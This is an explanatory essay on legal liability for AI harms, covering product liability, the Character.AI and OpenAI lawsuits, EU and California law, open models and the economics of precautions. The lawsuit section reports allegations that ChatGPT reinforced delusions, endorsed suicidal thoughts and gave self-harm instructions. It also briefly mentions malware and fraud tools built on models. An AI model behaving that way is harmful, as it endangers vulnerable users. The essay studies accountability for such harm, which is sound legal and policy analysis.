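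Product liability concerns the product more than the company's conduct. American law recognises three kinds of defect: faults in making a particular item, dangerous designs and missing warnings. A seller is strictly liable for a badly made item, meaning that it is liable however careful it was. For designs, many courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which is close to asking whether it was negligent. Every copy of a model is the same, so AI cases will mostly be about design and warnings.

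The rules apply only to products, and courts have often treated software as a service. They have also refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a publisher wasn't liable to two readers who became gravely ill after relying on its mushroom guide. A company that supplies only a component is usually liable if the component itself was defective or if the company substantially helped fit it into the finished product.

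| Party | Question in a negligence claim | Position under product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Did it test for foreseeable dangers and disclose known weaknesses? | Supplier of a component, unless it also sells the finished product |
| Inference provider | Did it ignore a warning or omit an ordinary safeguard? | Unclear, because running a model looks like a service |
| Deployer | Did it test the product in the setting where people use it? | Closest to an ordinary manufacturer |
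| User | Did the doctor check the notes? | Outside these rules, because the user sells nothing |

### Proving the cause and dividing the bill

A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's fault. This can be true of several parties at once. If a test by the software company would have caught the missing allergy, and so would a glance at the notes by the doctor, both the company and the doctor caused the injury.

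Courts also ask whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the fault. A crime or suicide used to break the legal connection between the fault and the harm in most cases, and it still can if the defendant had no reason to expect it. In a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

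Sometimes the victim can't tell which company was responsible. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that the pellet wasn't his. A fraud victim might use this rule against two careless inference providers if both served the criminals and nobody can tell whose model wrote the messages. The rule would not help against fifty providers if only one had been careless.

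When several parties are at fault, a jury usually assigns each a percentage of the blame. Suppose the patient's losses are $10 million, and the jury assigns 50 per cent to the software company, 30 per cent to the hospital and 20 per cent to the developer. The software company has no money. If the state makes each defendant pay only its own share, the patient gets $5 million. If the state applies joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $10 million from the developer alone, and the developer can then try to recover the hospital's share from the hospital.

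American states differ on this, and some mix the two rules. In California, a defendant may have to pay all of the economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. Joint liability protects victims when one defendant is bankrupt. It also gives them a reason to sue the richest company in the chain, often the model's developer, even if that company deserves little of the blame.

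### The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court records.

The most informative ruling came in a suit Megan Garcia filed in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. She sued Character.AI, its two founders, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims and that a chatbot app isn't a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claims against Alphabet and one other claim, but let the rest of the case continue.

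The judge treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in it, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not for her claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. This distinction lets a family avoid the mushroom case by suing over the service's design instead of its words. The judge also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

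Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services did not make Google responsible. Judge Conway kept Google in the case, partly because it might be liable as the maker of a component. Her decision suggests that a company further up the supply chain can't always escape a suit by blaming the company that sold the finished product. But she was only deciding whether the claims could proceed, so she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true.

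The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, and Garcia's case ended on 15 October. Moen reports that three other family suits against Character.AI ended that month too, and that the court file doesn't contain the terms of Garcia's settlement. No jury considered how much blame Google deserved.

The cases against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). In February 2026 the California Superior Court ordered that their case and several others be managed together (*Order Re*, 2026). *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) counts twelve cases and describes allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed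 suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves.

Microsoft is also a defendant in these cases. In August the judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. On 1 December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* described families still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

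In one of the coordinated cases, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The executor of her estate says ChatGPT had convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose". Adams took no part in his conversations with ChatGPT, so OpenAI would find it hard to enforce its terms of use against her estate. OpenAI has also failed to stop a separate suit on behalf of Soelberg's estate, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

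State attorneys general are suing OpenAI under consumer-protection law. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October with separate suits that share lawyers and long passages of text (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas has sued both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). A state that accuses a company of misleading consumers doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, so these suits may succeed where a family's would fail, but the penalties generally go to the state.

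*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) compares the litigation to the campaigns against cigarette makers and social networks. Even if the comparison is right, we will learn little from these cases about how to divide blame among a chain of companies, because OpenAI fills every role behind ChatGPT and can't blame a separate deployer.

### New laws in California and Europe

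California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself in a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI, for example, could not answer a California claim over the July break-in at Hugging Face by saying that its models had acted on their own.

The law doesn't create a new right to sue. A defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another party deserves some of the blame. In the hospital case, the software company could still blame the model's developer, but it could not blame the model as if it were an independent person.

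The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable if a defect causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or certain damage to property or data, even if they took reasonable care.

The claimant must still prove the defect and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This could help the injured patient, whose family can't inspect the model.

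If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control also counts as a manufacturer. A criminal's part in the harm doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim.

The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so people cheated by the ring with 2,000 fake accounts can't use it to recover their money. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. The defence could be important for AI because researchers often can't explain why a model failed, even afterwards. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier,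 but withdrew it in 2025.

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused a system. The bill would settle the dispute over whether software is a product, but courts would still have to decide which designs are defective.

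### Open models and safe harbours

Developers who publish weights for free often assume that nobody can sue them. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) argues that this assumption rests on charitable immunity, a doctrine that once protected hospitals and other charities from negligence claims. American courts began abandoning it in the 1940s because a careless charity injures people as badly as a careless business. In Choi's view, giving code or a model to the public is generous and useful, but doesn't remove the ordinary reasons for requiring care.

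A licence that disclaims the developer's liability doesn't settle who pays either. It may bind the people who download the model, but it doesn't bind a stranger they harm, who never agreed to it.

Ordinary negligence law need not be harsh on open developers. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, gives the example of WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails that criminals built on the open model GPT-J. EleutherAI, a group that began with volunteers, published GPT-J in 2021. A court would ask what its members could have foreseen then and what precautions they could reasonably have taken. They would have a good defence, since GPT-J was much weaker than today's models. A rich company would have a much worse defence if it published a model in 2026 after its own tests had revealed a serious danger.

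Nobel and colleagues also point out that openness is a matter of degree, because a developer can publish the weights but keep the training data or operating records secret. A blanket immunity for "open" AI would therefore protect companies that share very different amounts. It would also reward a company for publishing a model's weights, because the company would escape the liability it would have faced for hosting the model.

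The best argument for giving developers some legal protection is that a lawsuit can bankrupt them even if they win. Suppose a volunteer group has $200,000 and defending one case to the end costs $1 million. The group can't afford to defend even a case it would probably win, so it may stop publishing models, although the public benefits from them far more than the group does.

A safe harbour would protect developers that meet conditions set in advance. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would do this for AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use. A developer would be immune from many civil claims if it published technical documentation that let professionals judge the system's limits, but not if it had acted recklessly. Under such a law, the patient in the hospital case could still sue the doctor, who could have checked the summary, but the developer might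 owe nothing even if it could have fixed the fault cheaply.

Safe harbours work badly when the required steps are easy to complete and do little for safety. A developer that knows its model often omits allergies should not escape liability because it published the right document. Legislators could instead let courts presume that a developer took care if it passed recognised tests, and let a claimant rebut the presumption with evidence that the developer knew of a danger. This would make most cases cheaper to defend while leaving developers some reason to look for new dangers, whereas full protection gives them little reason to do more than the list requires.

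The EU directive's exemption for free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity is easier to defend. If a business builds that software into its own product, the business, not the volunteers, is liable for defects, so the victim can still claim against a company that earns money from the product. Models that companies give away to attract paying customers for something else will be harder to classify.

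### Finding the cheapest precaution

Suppose a fraud scheme has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding and would cost its victims $10 million if it did, so the expected loss is $1 million. The inference provider could spend $150,000 to halve that chance. The platform where the criminals meet their victims could spend $100,000 to cut it by 30 per cent, and the developer could spend $500,000 to cut it by 40 per cent. Assume that each measure removes its percentage of the risk that remains after the others.

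| Measures bought | Cost of measures | Chance of harm | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Developer's | $500,000 | 6% | $600,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Platform's | $100,000 | 7% | $700,000 | $800,000 |
| Provider's | $150,000 | 5% | $500,000 | $650,000 |
| Provider's and platform's | $250,000 | 3.5% | $350,000 | $600,000 |
| All three | $750,000 | 2.1% | $210,000 | $960,000 |

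The provider is the best choice if the law holds only one company responsible. But once the provider has acted, the platform can still prevent $150,000 of expected loss for $100,000, so both measures are worth taking. The developer's measure isn't worth its price, alone or with the others. Courts that search for a single least-cost avoider can therefore miss a second worthwhile precaution.

If the criminals run the model on their own machine, the provider's measure does nothing. The best remaining choice is the platform's measure alone, for a total of $800,000. Adding the developer's measure would prevent another $280,000 of expected loss, twice as much as when the provider could also help, but still less than the measure costs.

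This example may understate the benefit of the developer's spending, because one change to a model can affect everyone who uses it. If the same $500,000 reduced the risk of four separate schemes of this size, it would prevent $560,000 of expected loss even after the provider and the platform had acted. In real cases, nobody knows the percentages this precisely, and measures often overlap. If the platform stopped only criminals whom the provider would have stopped anyway, its $100,000 would prevent no additional loss.

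A negligence rule can produce the right result if courts apply Hand's formula well. The provider and the platform would each take its cheap precaution to avoid liability, and the developer would not have to take its expensive one. The victims would bear the remaining 3.5 per cent risk, because no company had been careless. Strict liability would make the companies pay for that harm too.

But strict liability can weaken companies' incentive to take care if they share every loss equally. Suppose the provider has acted, and each of the three companies must pay a third of any damages, regardless of the care it took. The platform's $100,000 measure would prevent $150,000 of loss, but the platform would save only its third, $50,000, so it would save money by leaving the risk in place.

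### Companies that cannot pay

Now suppose an AI-assisted attack would cause $10 billion of damage and has a 0.01 per cent chance of happening. The expected loss is again $1 million, so a measure that halved the chance would still be well worth its $150,000 cost.

The company that could take this measure is worth $1 billion. If the attack happens, the company loses all of that but can't pay the other $9 billion, so its own expected loss is $100,000. The measure would reduce that expected loss by $50,000 but cost $150,000, so liability gives the company no financial reason to buy it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment proof" problem in 1986.

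A company's ability to pay can change quickly, as Character.AI's did. Investors valued it at more than $1 billion in 2023, and it entered bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The company cited legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. No court had ordered it to pay damages for a death. Anyone who brings a new claim over its past conduct will have to compete with its other creditors.

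Larger companies can pay for larger harms, but not for all of them. A company worth $500 billion would face only half the expected cost of a pandemic that did $1 trillion of damage. After a bad enough disaster, there might be no working court to award damages.

Compulsory insurance could help with losses in the middle range. American nuclear power stations must carry insurance and, if any of them has a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. Because insurers might have to pay claims, they have a reason to inspect companies and charge careless ones more. But they need some idea of how likely a disaster is, and nobody has much data on AI disasters. Their policies also have limits, and losses above those limits would remain uninsured.

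The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. In the example, liability leaves out $900,000 of the expected loss. If the same carelessness had a 1 per cent chance of causing a minor accident, an extra $90 million in damages for that accident would add the missing $900,000 to the company's expected liability, and the company could afford it. The proposal fails if the disaster comes without a minor accident first, or if courts can't recognise a near miss.

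Potential victims can't easily sue before the harm happens. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were cautious about whether anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe. American courts generally require a claimant to show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, and a small risk to everyone rarely qualifies.

An advance rule avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on the company's wealth after a disaster. A regulator can order the $150,000 measure today and, if the company refuses, fine it an amount it can pay. This is the economic argument for testing and security requirements on the few systems that might cause enormous harm. It doesn't justify similar rules for ordinary mistakes, because companies can usually pay for the damage.

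Regulators can get the probability wrong too. If the true chance of the $10 billion attack were 0.001 per cent, the measure would prevent only $50,000 of expected loss, less than its $150,000 cost. Incident reports from developers could improve these estimates, but legislators will have to choose some precautions before they have good data.

### When one company relies on another's precautions

The calculations so far assume that each company's effort stays the same when the law changes another company's duties. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) drop this assumption in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a theoretical paper about a developer that makes a general model and a downstream firm that adapts it for a particular market. Laufer presents the argument without the mathematics in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article in Fast Company Middle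 East.

In the simplest version, a regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The developer then raises the model's safety from zero to a level *a*, and the downstream firm raises it further, to *b*. Safer products earn more, so the two companies share revenue equal to *b*. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue evenly, their profits are:

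- developer: *b*/2 − *a*²
- downstream firm: *b*/2 − (*b* − *a*)²

Either company can also withdraw, in which case both earn nothing.

Without regulation, the downstream firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety, because beyond that point a little more safety costs it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer knows the downstream firm will do this whatever the developer does. The developer also adds 0.25, so the finished product's safety reaches 0.50.

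Now the regulator requires the downstream firm to sell a product with safety of at least 0.40. The product already reaches 0.50 without this rule, but the rule lets the developer contribute nothing and leave the downstream firm to do all the work needed to reach 0.40. The developer's share of the revenue falls to 0.20, but it has no costs, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.20. The downstream firm stops at 0.40 because adding more would reduce its profit, so the rule lowers the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.40.

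The table shows this case and several others. Laufer and colleagues work out the first and last rows, and the other rows follow from their formulas.

| Minimum safety | Added by developer | Added by downstream firm | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Downstream firm: 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
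| Downstream firm: 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer: 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Developer: 0.50; downstream firm: 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, a rule on the downstream firm alone lowers safety if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.50. Below 0.375, the developer keeps contributing because it would lose more revenue than it saved by stopping. Above 0.50, the product has to be safer than it was without the rule. A strict downstream rule can raise safety a great deal, but it may leave the downstream firm with no profit, and a slightly stricter one could drive the firm out of the market if the developer did not help.

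Rules on both companies can make both better off. Each would gain if they both invested more, but each invests too little because it receives only half the revenue from its own extra effort. A promise to invest more isn't credible unless the law makes it binding, because the downstream firm moves last and can save money by breaking it. In the last row, the product is twice as safe as without regulation, and both companies earn more.

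The fuller version of the model lets the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that if both companies would have invested in both qualities without regulation, some weak rule on the downstream firm will still lower safety. Letting the companies renegotiate how they share revenue doesn't remove this problem. In their model, a rule on the developer alone never lowers safety.

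These results depend on strong assumptions: the regulator can measure safety as a single number and enforce the minimum perfectly, customers pay more for safer products, and costs rise with the square of effort. The proofs cover one developer and one downstream firm, without competitors. They also assume that the downstream firm can add to the developer's safety work but can't undo it, although Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

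The assumption that there is only one downstream firm may matter most, because a real developer sells the same model to thousands of businesses. If only hospitals' suppliers had to meet a minimum safety standard, a developer that cut its safety work would save some money on those suppliers but make its model less attractive to its other customers. It would have a stronger reason to cut safety work if every customer had to meet the same weak standard, or if a few regulated customers provided most of its revenue.

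Fast Company Middle East makes clear that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best. Researchers could look for the effect by comparing developers' safety spending before and after a downstream law comes into force. Colorado's law on automated decisions would be a poor test, because how safe a developer makes its AI model doesn't affect how hard it is to provide the required notices and human reviews.
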